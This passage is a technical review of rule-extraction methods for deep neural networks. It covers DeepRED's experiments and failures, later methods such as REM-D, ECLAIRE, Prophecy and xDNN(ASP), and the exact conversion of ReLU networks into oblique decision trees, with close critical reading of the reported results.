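All five experiments involved choosing between two classes. The MNIST task was to tell 0 from the other digits. The paper gives the digit as 1, but the thesis explains that "class 1" contained everything except zeros. The letter network could distinguish all 26 letters, but Zilke and colleagues extracted rules for only one of them. They invented artif-I and artif-II to compare the extracted rules with known definitions.

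The experiments varied three settings. C4.5 stopped splitting when one class made up 92%, 95% or 99% of the cases at a node, or when the node held no more than 2%, 1% or 0% of the training cases. RxREN was either off or allowed to lower accuracy by up to 5% or 10%. DeepRED received 10%, 25%, 50% or all of the training cases. This makes 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations per problem. No tree could be more than ten tests deep, and each run was limited to 10,000 MB of memory and 24 hours.

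The baseline was C4.5, trained on the same inputs with the network's answers as labels. It used the same stopping rules and depth limit as DeepRED but without RxREN pruning, so it ran 12 times per problem. This baseline is a weak representative of query-based methods because it generates no new inputs. Zilke had found a working copy of TREPAN but decided that extending it would take about as much effort as implementing another method.

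### Why nearly half of the runs failed

| Problem | Runs | Finished | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Letter recognition | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| artif-I | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| artif-II | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Parity | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In total, 65 of 141 runs (46%) failed. Some problems have fewer than 36 runs because Zilke and colleagues did not count a run with pruning if RxREN found nothing to remove. RxREN never found anything to remove for parity, because setting any input to zero reverses the correct answer wherever that input was 1, in about half of the cases.

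Every memory failure happened while DeepRED was merging rules, usually in the first round. Most timeouts happened earlier, while C4.5 was growing trees from large training sets. Zilke had expected problems with many inputs to be the hardest, and MNIST did have the lowest success rate. But artif-I has only five inputs and 15 hidden units, and two thirds of its runs ran out of memory. The artif-II network has the same layers and failed about half as often. Whether DeepRED can handle a network therefore depends on the trees that C4.5 grows between its layers as well as on its size, and those trees depend on the function and the training data.

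All four successful MNIST runs used pruning. One run without pruning produced rules from a tenth of the training cases, but the 24 hours ended before the computer had finished measuring their fidelity. It produced 275,104 rules, or about 228 for each of those cases. If at most one rule applies to each case, as in CRED, more than 99% of the rules applied to none of them. DeepRED deletes a rule only if its terms contradict each other, so it keeps rules for combinations of pixels that never occur.

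The MNIST runs that finished were not much more useful. One produced a single one-term rule that agreed with the network on 87% of the test images. Another reached 94% but used 120,426 terms. The baseline reached about 94% with eight terms and 96% with 271.

Pruning also reduced size on the other problems. Zilke and colleagues compared 13 groups of runs that differed only in pruning, and in eight of them DeepRED finished only when it pruned. Allowing a 5% loss of accuracy always reduced the number of terms, often by orders of magnitude. The effect on fidelity was mixed. Allowing a 10% loss gave the best fidelity on artif-I, but on MNIST it gave much worse fidelity than allowing 5%.

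### Short rules for artif-I

In both artificial problems, x₁ is 0, 0.5 or 1, x₂ is a multiple of 0.25 from 0 to 1, and the other three inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. In artif-I, a case belongs to class 2 if any of these conditions holds, and otherwise to class 1:

- x₁ = x₂
- x₁ > x₂ and x₃ > 0.4
- x₃ > x₄ > x₅ and x₂ > 0

An axis-parallel tree needs only a few thresholds to compare x₁ with x₂ because they have few possible values. Comparing x₃, x₄ and x₅ is harder. In artif-II, "x₅ > 0.8" replaces that comparison, so a small tree can represent the whole definition.

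DeepRED beat the baseline on artif-I. One of its rule sets had four rules with 12 terms and a fidelity of about 93%, while a comparable result from the baseline had 35 rules with 265 terms and a fidelity of about 92%. DeepRED's four rules for class 1 were:

- x₁ ≤ 0 and 0 < x₂ ≤ 0.5
- x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ > 0.5
- 0 < x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.25 and x₃ ≤ 0.38
- x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.75 and x₃ ≤ 0.38

(The thesis prints "x₁ > 0" in the last rule. This is probably a misprint, since it would make the rule above it superfluous, and Zilke reports that removing any of the four lowers fidelity by at least 4 percentage points.)

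The rules capture the first two conditions almost exactly, and the threshold of 0.38 is close to the true 0.4. But they omit the condition x₃ > x₄ > x₅, because RxREN had removed x₄ and x₅. That condition matters mainly when x₁ is less than x₂, which is true of 6 of the 15 combinations of x₁ and x₂. Three random numbers fall in a given order one time in six, so omitting the condition makes the rules wrong in 6/15 × 1/6 = 6.7% of all cases, which accounts for nearly all of the missing fidelity.

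DeepRED's rules were therefore short because they omitted the hard part of the problem. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of looking inside the network from the benefit of pruning. Zilke and colleagues suggest that DeepRED used the network's inner structure to find an efficient description, and it may have. But a small C4.5 tree can express the same four rules, and the baseline might have found that tree if it had also received only x₁, x₂ and x₃.

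On artif-II the baseline's rules were shorter and much more faithful than DeepRED's. Zilke and colleagues had expected a direct tree to do well on such a problem, but they could not say why the network's inner structure led DeepRED to poor rules. One possible reason is that errors from several layers of trees add up.

Zilke concluded that DeepRED clearly outperformed the baseline in two of the five cases, but in slides, Zilke and colleagues claimed an advantage in most of the cases they analysed. Even the two clear wins came from a comparison that favoured DeepRED, which had up to 36 attempts at each problem while the baseline had 12.

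### More training data did not always help

Zilke and colleagues expected DeepRED's fidelity to rise with the number of training cases. It rose when they used 25% of the cases instead of 10%, but with more than 25%, fidelity on artif-II and letter recognition often fell, while the baseline more often improved. They left the cause to future research.

The comparison also covers only runs that finished with a fidelity of at least 77%. Runs with more data may be more likely to fail, so the runs that finished with all the training cases may differ from those that finished with a quarter of them in other ways besides the amount of data.

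The letter results are some evidence that DeepRED's rules follow the network and not just the patterns in the data. The rules' fidelity was about 3 percentage points higher than their accuracy. This is about the largest difference possible, since the network was wrong on 2.7% of the test cases, and it means the rules reproduced nearly all of the network's mistakes. But the network made only about 12 mistakes on the 438 test cases. The other three trained networks were so accurate that fidelity and accuracy could hardly differ.

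### Learning parity from 150 of 256 combinations

The parity network computes whether the number of true inputs is odd. Zilke built it by hand from copies of a small circuit that takes two values, a and b. One unit computes 7a + 7b − 10, which is positive only if both values are 1. Another computes −7a − 7b + 3, which is positive only if both are 0. A unit in the next layer has a weight of −7 from each of these and a bias of 3. It is on only if both are off, which happens when exactly one of a and b is 1. Four circuits combine the eight inputs in pairs, two more combine the results, and a last one gives the answer.

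Zilke and colleagues trained on 150 of the 256 possible combinations of eight inputs, about 59%, and tested on the other 106. The C4.5 baseline never did better than chance on the test cases. The reason is clearest at a leaf seven tests deep, which only two combinations can reach. They differ in a single input, so they have opposite answers. If one of them was in the training data, C4.5 gives the other the wrong answer.

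With all 150 training cases, DeepRED's rules agreed with the network on every test case. The hidden units had divided the problem into steps that C4.5 can learn. If the four combinations of a and b are equally common, testing a has no gain for predicting whether exactly one of the two is 1, but a gain of 0.31 bits for predicting whether both are. Knowing whether both are 1 then has a gain of 0.31 bits for predicting whether exactly one is. C4.5 can therefore find a useful first test for every unit, although it can find none for parity as a whole.

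Zilke and colleagues write that the baseline would need all 256 combinations to extract the same rules. Even all 256 would not be enough under C4.5's usual stopping rule, because no single test would have any gain at the root and C4.5 would stop before making the first split.

DeepRED's perfect rule set had 128 rules with eight terms each, the minimum for parity with eight inputs. A reader would learn little from those 1,024 terms. The rules between neighbouring layers are far easier to follow because each describes a comparison of two values, but DeepRED discards them after merging. Zilke suggested a version that would mark these intermediate rules with brackets in the final rules.

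He also pointed out that the method works on part of a network. To describe a hidden unit in terms of the inputs, one removes the layers after it and treats the unit as the output. To describe the unit in terms of an earlier hidden layer, one also removes everything before that layer and uses that layer's recorded activations as the inputs.

### How four cases can be enough

For parity with four inputs, Zilke and colleagues say that four of the 16 possible cases can be sufficient in the best case. They give this example:

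| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | Exactly one of x₁, x₂ is 1 | Exactly one of x₃, x₄ is 1 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | No | No | Even |
| 1101 | No | Yes | Odd |
| 1000 | Yes | No | Odd |
| 0110 | Yes | Yes | Even |

The first pair of inputs takes all four possible values (00, 11, 10 and 01), and so does the second pair. The two results in the middle columns also occur in all four combinations. The table therefore covers every possible input to each small circuit, but only a quarter of the possible inputs to the whole network. The potential saving grows with the number of inputs, because each circuit still has only four cases to cover.

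But these four cases are sufficient only if C4.5 tests the right inputs. In every row, x₃ is the opposite of x₁, so C4.5 cannot distinguish their effects. For the unit that is on when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, it could produce the rule "x₃ = 0 and x₂ = 1", which fits all four cases but is wrong for 0100, where x₁ is 0. The weights would rule out x₃, because this unit has no link from it, but DeepRED does not use them. Letting each tree test only the units with a link to the one it describes would avoid this mistake.

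In practice DeepRED needed many more cases. On the eight-input network, it reached a fidelity above 90% with 75 training cases, about 29% of all combinations, and 100% only with 150. It still did much better than the baseline, but the network was ideal for the method because its hidden units are close to switches and each has a simple logical meaning. Zilke built the network by hand because training one to solve parity is difficult, so the experiment does not show that DeepRED could recover parity from a network that had learned it.

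### Was DeepRED the first method for deep networks?

Zilke and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had explicitly tested a rule-extraction algorithm on deep networks before. This is too broad as a general claim, because Towell and Shavlik's 1993 promoter network already had more than one level of hidden units, although they had built it from biologists' rules. Zilke and colleagues also acknowledge that query-based methods had never depended on the number of layers.

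It is more convincing to claim only that DeepRED was the first method to grow trees between successive hidden layers of an ordinary trained network. Other researchers also found little earlier work. Bologna and Hayashi (2017), in *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks*, noted that few rule-extraction methods dealt with networks trained by deep learning. As late as 2021, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues counted only two decompositional methods that work on arbitrary deep networks, DeepRED and an optimised version called REM-D.

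The tests covered only a small part of the range of networks usually called "deep". The MNIST network had about 7,900 weights and biases, nearly all of them between the pixels and the first ten hidden units. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters according to Gilpin and colleagues, over 6,000 times as many. None of the trained networks had more than two hidden layers. Each problem also had only one network, so it is unclear how much retraining from different starting weights would change the results.

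Gilpin and colleagues describe DeepRED's trees as large but closely faithful to the original network, and the method as slow and memory-intensive. They are right about the size, running time and memory use, but "closely faithful" fits only the parity result well. On MNIST, reaching 94% fidelity took over 120,000 terms, and on artif-I, the rules that reached 93% left out a whole condition.

*Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, a later paper from the same research group by González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, changes the network instead of the algorithm, retraining it so that rules are easier to extract. The rules describe the retrained network, so anyone who wants to understand the original must also check that retraining has not changed its answers.

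## Later methods that avoid the growth of rules

DeepRED often ran out of memory because it replaces each term in a rule's condition separately and then has to combine the replacements. A later method, ECLAIRE, replaces the whole condition at once, so it has nothing to combine. Other later methods avoid the problem by leaving the hidden units' activations in the finished tree or rules, but the reader then has to interpret units that have no names.

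### REM-D, a faster DeepRED

Shams and colleagues published REM-D in 2021 in a paper on health data. According to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, REM-D follows the same procedure as DeepRED with two changes. It grows its trees with C5.0, which is faster than C4.5 and usually performs better. It also merges rules as soon as it finds them, so unlike DeepRED, it does not have to store the intermediate rules for every layer.

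These changes save time and memory, but the combinations remain, and REM-D's running time still grows exponentially. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran REM-D, and a version of DeepRED that also used C5.0, on a network trained on only 1,000 cases with ten inputs. Neither method finished within six hours when C5.0 could split nodes with fewer than 25 cases.

### How ECLAIRE replaces whole conditions

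ECLAIRE, short for "Efficient CLAuse-wIse Rule Extraction", treats each hidden layer separately:

1. Run the training cases through the network and record every layer's activations and the network's answers.
2. For one hidden layer, use C5.0 to learn rules that predict the answer from that layer's activations.
3. Take one of these rules and mark each training case "yes" or "no" according to whether it satisfies the rule's whole condition.
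4. Use C5.0 to learn rules that predict this mark from the inputs. Keep the ones that conclude "yes", and give them the class that the original rule predicts.
5. Do the same for the layer's other rules, then for the other hidden layers, and pool all the resulting rules.

In the example from the CRED paper, ECLAIRE would grow a single tree to predict whether "h₂ > 0.5" and "h₁ ≤ 0.6" are both true, instead of one tree for each term. If C5.0 tested i₁ first, it could find the shortest description directly: i₁ = b, or i₁ = a and i₀ ≤ 0.3.

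Each hidden layer now adds to the number of rules rather than multiplying it. Suppose C5.0 finds 3 rules for each hidden layer and 3 input rules for each of their conditions. Each layer then contributes 9 rules, so a network with three hidden layers has 27, and a fourth layer would add 9 more. In the earlier example, term-by-term substitution gave over 14 million combinations for three hidden layers.

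ECLAIRE also keeps errors from building up with depth. Each of its rules depends on two approximations, one from the inputs to a condition and one from that condition to the answer, however many layers the network has.

### Running time and conflicting rules

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proved that ECLAIRE runs in polynomial time. A tree grown from N training cases has at most N leaves, so C5.0 finds at most N rules for a layer. ECLAIRE then runs C5.0 once for each of these rules. If a single run takes time proportional to at most N²m, where m is the largest number of units or inputs in any layer, the total for d hidden layers is at most proportional to

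d × N × N²m = dN³m

Checking which cases satisfy which rules adds at most another N³ per layer, because there are N cases and up to N rules with up to N − 1 terms each. Doubling the number of layers therefore doubles the limit, and doubling the number of training cases multiplies it by eight. The layers do not depend on each other, so a computer can also process several at once, whereas DeepRED and REM-D have to process them in order.

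Since ECLAIRE pools rules from different layers, a case may satisfy rules for different classes. ECLAIRE then takes a majority vote. If a patient satisfies three rules for "disease" and two for "healthy", ECLAIRE predicts "disease". A case that satisfies no rule gets a default class. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare the method to a random forest, where some of the trees' errors cancel out in the vote. But the vote makes individual rules less informative. A physician who finds that a patient satisfies a rule for "disease" still has to check all the other rules to know the prediction.

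### ECLAIRE against DeepRED, REM-D and C5.0

The experiments covered six problems:

- XOR: 1,000 artificial cases with ten inputs between 0 and 1. The class depends on whether exactly one of the first two inputs rounds to 1, and the other eight are irrelevant.
- ER status: whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors, predicted from the activity of 1,000 genes in 1,980 patients.
- Tumour type: which of two types of breast cancer a patient has, predicted from 1,004 gene measurements in 1,695 patients.
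- MAGIC: whether a telescope signal comes from a gamma ray, with 19,020 cases and ten inputs.
- MiniBooNE: whether a signal in a particle detector comes from an electron neutrino, with 130,065 cases and 50 inputs.
- Letters: 20,000 images of the 26 capital letters, described by 16 inputs.

The networks had two hidden layers for the breast-cancer problems and Letters, three for XOR and MAGIC, and five for MiniBooNE. The DeepRED column refers to the version with C5.0. In the last column, C5.0 learned directly from the inputs, with the network's answers as labels, like the C4.5 baseline in DeepRED's own experiments. All figures are averages over five divisions of the data into training and test cases:

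| Problem | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | C5.0 on the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 88.1%, 9,150 rules | 88.2%, 3,337 rules | 91.4%, 87 rules | 53.0%, 1 rule |
| ER status | 92.3%, 4,141 rules | 92.3%, 1,573 rules | 94.7%, 48 rules | 93.0%, 22 rules |
| Tumour type | 89.3%, 599 rules | 89.4%, 71 rules | 89.4%, 30 rules | 89.3%, 13 rules |
| MAGIC | 81.0%, 5,143 rules | 81.1%, 3,617 rules | 87.4%, 396 rules | 85.4%, 58 rules |
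| MiniBooNE | 86.4%, 263 rules | 87.3%, 1,183 rules | 94.6%, 1,485 rules | 94.1%, 151 rules |
| Letters | 4.1%, 16,203 rules | 4.0%, 13,144 rules | 55.7%, 1,219 rules | 60.3%, 468 rules |

The percentages are fidelity scores. ECLAIRE matched or beat DeepRED and REM-D on every problem, with far fewer rules on all but MiniBooNE. DeepRED and REM-D produced small rule sets on MiniBooNE because they finished in time only when C5.0 was barred from splitting any node with less than 2.5% or 3% of the training cases. On Letters the limit had to be 30%, which is far too coarse to separate 26 letters, and both methods did about as well as guessing.

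DeepRED's and REM-D's rule counts also varied widely. For XOR, DeepRED averaged 9,150 rules with a standard deviation of 16,010, while ECLAIRE averaged 87 with a standard deviation of 16. Shams and colleagues had attributed REM-D's variation to the networks' different starting weights. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead attribute the variation to term-by-term substitution. A decision tree can change considerably when its training cases change slightly, and substitution multiplies the differences between trees.

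The costs were as follows:

| Problem | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | C5.0 on the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 391 s, 20.4 GB | 116 s, 0.8 GB | 4 s, 0.5 GB | 0.2 s, 0.3 GB |
| ER status | 329 s, 13.3 GB | 155 s, 7.3 GB | 61 s, 9.5 GB | 21 s, 1.7 GB |
| Tumour type | 523 s, 1.8 GB | 129 s, 11.7 GB | 54 s, 4.8 GB | 17 s, 0.3 GB |
| MAGIC | 708 s, 11.7 GB | 356 s, 8.5 GB | 58 s, 1.3 GB | 3 s, 0.9 GB |
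| MiniBooNE | 3,983 s, 22.4 GB | 2,981 s, 20.0 GB | 2,931 s, 3.6 GB | 87 s, 17.6 GB |
| Letters | 2,849 s, 46.1 GB | 1,577 s, 37.9 GB | 473 s, 2.8 GB | 5 s, 1.5 GB |

Since both DeepRED and REM-D used C5.0 here, the difference between them mostly reflects REM-D's earlier merging, which made it 1.3 to 4 times as fast. ECLAIRE was faster still, although on MiniBooNE it barely beat REM-D, whose trees were much more restricted. It sometimes needed more memory than REM-D because it ran up to six processes at once. (The 11.7 GB for REM-D on tumour type may be a misprint, because the text of the paper says that ECLAIRE used more memory than REM-D on both breast-cancer problems.)

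ECLAIRE does less well in comparison with the last column. On XOR, C5.0 failed because no single test has a useful gain, which is also why C4.5 had failed on parity. It returned one rule with no conditions. ECLAIRE reached 91.4%, and its rules rarely mentioned the eight irrelevant inputs, but it used 87 rules when four two-term rules define the problem exactly. On the other five problems, ECLAIRE's fidelity ranged from 4.6 percentage points below C5.0's to 2 points above it, with two to ten times as many rules. Using the hidden layers therefore made a large difference only on XOR, which was designed to be hard for trees.

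C5.0 trained on the true classes, without any network, was more accurate than ECLAIRE's rules on three of the six problems. One of these was tumour type, where always predicting the more common type would have been right for 91.3% of patients, a higher accuracy than any of the rule sets achieved.

C5.0 was part of the reason for ECLAIRE's low fidelity on Letters. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used CART instead, fidelity rose from 55.7% to 85.3%, with 3,706 rules. But CART trained directly on the network's predictions reached 85.2% with 1,094 rules. When they also treated the inputs as another layer, ECLAIRE's fidelity rose to 88.8%, with about 4,800 rules.

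All these results are somewhat optimistic because, for each method, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried several minimum sizes for splitting a node and reported the one that did best on the test cases. On the two breast-cancer problems, they tried 14 sizes for ECLAIRE but only three for DeepRED and REM-D. One of the published accuracies must also be wrong. They report that the MiniBooNE network was 97.9% accurate, but ECLAIRE's rules were 91.4% accurate and disagreed with the network on only 5.4% of cases, so the network cannot have been more than 96.8% accurate.

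### What ECLAIRE leaves out

Unlike DeepRED, ECLAIRE never relates one hidden layer to another, so its rules do not follow the network's computation. It uses each layer only as a source of conditions that may be easier to learn than the network's output. The layers are partly interchangeable. On MiniBooNE, using only every third hidden layer halved the running time and the number of rules, and fidelity hardly changed.

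This shortcut would fail on the eight-input parity network that DeepRED described perfectly. In that network's last hidden layer, one unit is on when the first four inputs and the last four both contain an odd number of 1s. The network's answer is easy to predict from this layer, but ECLAIRE would then have to describe the layer's conditions in terms of the eight inputs, and no single input has any gain for predicting them. If ECLAIRE starts from an earlier layer, predicting the final answer becomes the problem, because no single unit there has any gain for it. DeepRED succeeded because each of its trees only had to describe one layer in terms of the layer before it.

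Two-input XOR does not have this difficulty. For example, a hidden unit might be on when the first input is high and the second is low, and a test on either input helps predict whether the unit is on. ECLAIRE can therefore use the features a hidden layer computes, but only if C5.0 can predict that layer directly from the inputs and the answer directly from that layer.

### Trees that stop at the hidden units

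Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, avoided the growth of rules that substitution causes by leaving out that step. They grew a separate tree for each hidden layer of a ReLU network and kept the layer's units as the tree's tests. They trained networks with up to ten hidden layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

For each layer, they recorded which units were on for each of the 55,000 training images, giving every image a code of ones and zeros. They listed the distinct codes, labelled each with the most common class among its images, and grew a CART tree in which each split depends on whether one unit is on. To classify a new image, one runs the network up to that layer and passes the code to the tree, so the tree replaces only the later layers.

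For an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, the averages over three training runs were:

| Hidden layer | Distinct codes | Tests in the tree | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

In the first layer, almost every image has its own code. In later layers, images of the same digit increasingly share codes. By the seventh layer, a tree needs only nine yes/no tests, the minimum for separating ten classes.

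KT and M-of-N had also treated hidden units as switches, which can fail for ReLU units. The approach worked here because the layers were wide. In the MNIST networks with 100 units per layer, no two training images of different digits had the same code. In networks with 20 units per layer, some images of different digits did share a code, often because of unusual images. In one such network, four oddly written 5s had the same code as 3,221 images of 3s.

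Mouton and Davel report the trees' accuracy but not their fidelity. Their wide MNIST networks were wrong on at most 2.18% of the test images, and the tree for the tenth layer was wrong on 2.19%. The network and the tree can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong, which is at most about 4.4% of the images, so the tree's fidelity is at least about 95.6%.

Ignoring rare codes can shrink the tree further. Keeping only codes that at least 100 images shared reduced the fifth layer's tree from 14 tests to 9 and lowered its accuracy from 97.85% to 96.41%. The same rule left no codes in the first two layers, which are closest to the pixels and whose trees most need shrinking.

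### Rules with a proof

Prophecy is a software tool that also grows trees over a hidden layer, but it keeps only the best paths. Exact conversion produces a tree equivalent to the whole network, whereas Prophecy looks for individual rules that reliably predict one kind of output. The method dates from 2019, and Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe its current version in *Prophecy*.

Prophecy grows a tree that predicts a property chosen by the user, such as "the network outputs 5" or "the network's output is correct", from the activations of a layer the user also chooses. The tree uses either the activation values or only whether each unit is on. Prophecy keeps a path as a rule only if all the training cases at its leaf have the same label. It then uses new cases to measure each rule's precision (the share of cases satisfying the rule that have the property) and recall (the share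 of cases with the property that satisfy the rule).

On an MNIST network, one rule for the digit 5 had 12 conditions. On new images, its precision was 100% and its recall was 78%, so it missed the other 22% of 5s. A rule for the digit 2, based on which units in the previous layer were on, had a precision of 95% but a recall of only 18%.

Prophecy can also try to prove a rule with Marabou, a program that searches for inputs that violate a given claim about a network. To make the search manageable, Prophecy limits the pixels and activations to the ranges observed in the training images that satisfy the rule. For each digit other than the one the rule predicts, Marabou then looks for an input within these ranges that the network would rate higher for that digit than for the predicted one. If it shows that no such input exists for any of them, the rule holds throughout these ranges.

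The proof of the rule for the digit 5 took 15 seconds. But that rule uses the network's last layer, whose ten units are apparently the scores for the ten digits. It requires unit 5 to be above 2,202.6 and puts upper limits on the other nine, so it is little more than a definition of the network answering 5. In a 20-minute attempt to prove the rule for the digit 2, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the other three.

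A successful proof may also cover as little as one image. If the first attempt fails, Prophecy fixes the layer's activations at their values for a single image and, if necessary, fixes the pixels too. The final attempt always succeeds because it only checks the network's output for an image that already satisfied the rule.

### xDNN(ASP) keeps the hidden units and defines them

xDNN(ASP), from January 2026, also leaves hidden units in its rules, but it doesn't stop at one layer. Its logic program contains rules for every layer, from the output back to the inputs. "ASP" stands for answer set programming, the kind of logic programming it uses.

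*xDNN(ASP)* gives the complete result for a small network that computes whether exactly one of two yes/no inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers, but the program mentions only one unit from each. If u is the unit in the first hidden layer and v the one in the second, the rules are:

- Class 0 if v ≤ −0.37
- Class 1 if it does not follow that v ≤ −0.37
- v ≤ −0.37 if u ≤ 0.22
- v ≤ −0.37 if u > 0.75
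- u ≤ 0.22 if both inputs are 0
- u > 0.75 if both inputs are 1

A reader can follow an answer back through the layers, which is impossible with ECLAIRE's rules. The example also shows why thresholds are sometimes necessary. The activation of u is positive for all four combinations of inputs, so knowing only that u is on would not distinguish between them.

The second rule relies on a default, by which xDNN(ASP) treats a condition as false whenever it cannot derive it. DeepRED might instead use separate rules for "v ≤ −0.37" and "v > −0.37". The default saves rules, but if C5.0 misses some of the cases in which a condition is true, the program will treat it as false there without warning.

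The main xDNN(ASP) experiments used networks with only one hidden layer, so they do not test how well the method works on deeper networks. On ECLAIRE's XOR problem, the five reported networks were between 95.1% and 96.3% accurate, and the extracted programs between 92.6% and 94.0%. ECLAIRE's rules had reached 91.8%, but from a network with three hidden layers. In a direct comparison on one of the new networks, ECLAIRE's accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99.5% across the five divisions of the data, while xDNN(ASP)'s varied less. On a harder version of the problem with three relevant inputs, the networks were 90.3% to 92.3% accurate and the programs 80.7% to 83.4%.

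*xDNN(ASP)* uses "fidelity" to mean the program's accuracy divided by the network's, not the rate at which the two agree. In the best XOR result, the program is 94.0% accurate and the network is 96.3% accurate, so the ratio is 97.6%. But if the two have no mistakes in common, they agree on only 90.3% of cases.

The hidden units in the rules did help in choosing a smaller network. A score based on how often each unit occurred in the program suggested that only a few of the 128 units in one network mattered. A new network with ten hidden units was just as accurate, at 92.1% compared with 91.9% for the original.

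### What a test on an unnamed unit explains

In one of Mouton and Davel's trees, the first test checks whether unit 66 in the last hidden layer is on, and if it is, the tree classifies the image as a 0. This explains almost nothing about why the network recognised a 0 unless the reader knows what switches unit 66 on. The problem is greatest in the last layers, where the trees are smallest, because the earlier layers have already largely separated the digits. Units in the first layer are easier to interpret because each is a weighted sum of pixels, but the tree for that layer has 4,682 tests.

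One reply is to show what a unit responds to. After each test, Mouton and Davel print two heatmaps. One averages the training images that reach the test and turn the unit on, and the other averages those that leave it off. For unit 66, the "on" heatmap clearly shows a 0. The heatmaps show which images the unit separates from the others, but not which parts of an image turn the unit on or off. Mouton and Davel suggest replacing the averages with methods that estimate how much each pixel contributed.

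Prophecy has a more rigorous way of tracing a rule about hidden units back to the inputs. It starts with the values of all the pixels in one image, which together guarantee that the image satisfies the rule. It then tries dropping each pixel in turn, using a solver such as Marabou to check that the remaining ones still guarantee this. The pixels left at the end are enough to guarantee the output, whatever the values of the others. The result explains the network's answer for that image only, and each pixel requires another call to the solver.

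Feature-Guided Analysis, which grew out of Prophecy in 2023, connects hidden units to features that people label in images, such as "pedestrian moving" or "shadow present". A tree predicts each label from the units' activations, and the method keeps the pure path that covers the most training images. The original study used 450 images for a network that follows the centre line of airport runways and 4,000 images for a network that detects objects on roads.

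Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, attempted to replicate it in November 2025. The original code was not public and the runway images belonged to Boeing, so they wrote a new implementation and tested it on MNIST and on microscope images of three types of lymphoma. For each feature they took the best rule, and the averages on test images were:

| Images | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
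|---|---|---|---|
| Runways (original study) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| Roads (original study) | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

Formica and colleagues conclude that the method is more precise than the original study suggested, but their features were much easier. Each was a class that the network had learned to recognise, or a group of such classes. "Circle", for example, meant any 0, 6, 8 or 9, whereas the road network had not learned to detect whether a pedestrian was moving. The lymphoma labels were easier still, because the researchers divided each image into small patches, kept only those that a network of the same design classified with a score above 95%, and labelled them using its answers.

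The rules also depended heavily on the particular network. Average recall on MNIST ranged from 60.3% to 82.3% across three network designs. Retraining one design on different parts of the data changed recall by up to 10.5 percentage points on MNIST and up to 22.6 on lymphoma, while precision hardly changed.

A rule for a named feature does not show that the network uses that feature. Formica and colleagues tested all 375 groups of two, three or four digits. The rule for 1 and 6 covered 94.3% of the training images of these digits, but the rule for "circle" covered only 69.8% of the images in its group. They take this as a sign that the network does not reason as people do. It may also mean that, once the network has separated the digits, a tree can find a rule for almost any group of them by ruling out the rest. An average MNIST rule has 23 conditions, so people may read only its label, and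 a human label on a rule about hidden units can suggest more understanding than there is.

Prophecy can monitor a network in operation and label each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, depending on which rules the activations satisfy. An operator could act on these labels without knowing what the individual units respond to. On MNIST, a rule for detecting the network's mistakes was right in 80% of the cases it flagged, but it found only 30% of the mistakes.

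Gopinath and colleagues also tried this on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. They used 400 images of cars and trucks that CLIP had classified correctly and 97 that it had misclassified, and they consider the resulting rules promising. The best rule for correct answers had a precision of 67.0% on the test images. The published percentages imply that the test set contained 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones, so a rule that labeled every image as correctly classified would have had a precision of 67.1%. With 263,168 activations to choose from and fewer than 500 images, a tree can easily find tests that fit the training images by chance.

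## Exact conversion of piecewise-linear networks

DeepRED and ECLAIRE grow their trees from recorded activations, so their results usually only approximate the network. The weights of a ReLU network, however, determine a tree with oblique splits that gives the same output as the network for every input, and computing this tree requires no training.

### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

A ReLU unit outputs its sum unchanged when it is on (the sum is positive) and outputs zero when it is off. Suppose the first hidden layer computes h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a unit in the second layer computes the sum 3h₁ − h₂. If both first-layer units are on, this sum is 3(2x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 5x₁ + 4x₂. If only h₁ is on, it is 6x₁ + 3x₂, which is also a weighted sum of the inputs.

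The test for whether the second-layer unit is on therefore compares a weighted sum of the inputs with zero, which is an oblique split. The weights depend on which first-layer units are on. A decision tree has the same structure, since the results of earlier tests determine which test comes next.

### The effective matrix

The general calculation multiplies matrices. In the notation of Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Wᵢ contains the weights from layer i to layer i + 1, where layer 0 is the input. Aᵢ describes the activation pattern of hidden layer i. For ReLU units it is a diagonal matrix, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The effective matrices are then

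D₀ = W₀
Dᵢ = Wᵢ Aᵢ Dᵢ₋₁

Multiplying Dᵢ by the inputs gives the sum for each unit in layer i + 1, before the ReLU. The zeros in Aᵢ remove the contributions of the units that are off.

The tree follows from these matrices:

1. Test the first layer's units one after another. The test for unit j is whether row j of D₀, multiplied by the inputs, is above zero.
2. On each branch, the answers determine A₁. Use it to calculate D₁ for that branch.
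3. Test the second layer's units with the rows of D₁, and continue in the same way through the remaining hidden layers.
4. At each leaf, store the last effective matrix, which gives the network's output as a linear function of the inputs.

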